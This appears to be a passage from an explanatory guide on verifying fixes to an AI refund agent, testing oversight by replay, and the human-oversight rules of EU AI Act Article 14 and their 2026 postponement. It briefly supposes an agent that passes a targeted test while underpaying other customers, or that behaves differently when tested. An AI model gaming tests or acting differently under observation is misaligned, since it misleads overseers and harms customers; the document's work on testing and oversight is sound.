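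To find out whether the correction worked, the shop should run the same order again and then try new orders with the same feature, here a discount. If 29 new discounted orders in a row are correct, the shop can be about 95% confident that the agent now gets fewer than 10% of discounted orders wrong. The shop should also run the uncorrected version on the same orders. If that version gets them right too, the orders don't trigger the fault, so the test hasn't shown that the correction worked.

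The shop should also test orders without a discount. If the agent has learned to pay everyone $20 less, it will pass the test on discounted orders and underpay everybody else. The shop should then repeat the test in a new session and on other copies of the agent. Finally, it should compare the error rate in its random audits of real refunds before and after the change, in case the agent behaves differently during tests.

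Researchers can test the effect of a correction made partway through a task by replaying the task with and without it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replay to study failures by agents doing simulated office work. In its test of live oversight, an AI supervisor sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one action during the task. The agent then continues by itself. A needless intervention counts against the supervisor because it can spoil work that would have succeeded. Such a test can show whether a correction made one task succeed, but not whether the agent will avoid the same mistake in the next task.

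### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include certain systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, but probably not a shop's refund program. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

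The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that select job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment also clarified a grace period for existing systems.

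Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the changes. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum delay, or require a test with planted errors. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should maintain that competence while AI does the routine work, or how to verify it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective.

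A company could therefore provide a working stop button and a course on automation bias while its overseers still missed most faults. Gan and Gan cite research in which training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so making people aware of it may not be enough. But the word "effectively" gives regulators a reason to ask for more than a list of features, and a company could answer with its overseers' results on familiar and unfamiliar planted errors. In the United States, airport screeners already have to take a remedial course if their monthly scores on planted threats fall below the standard.
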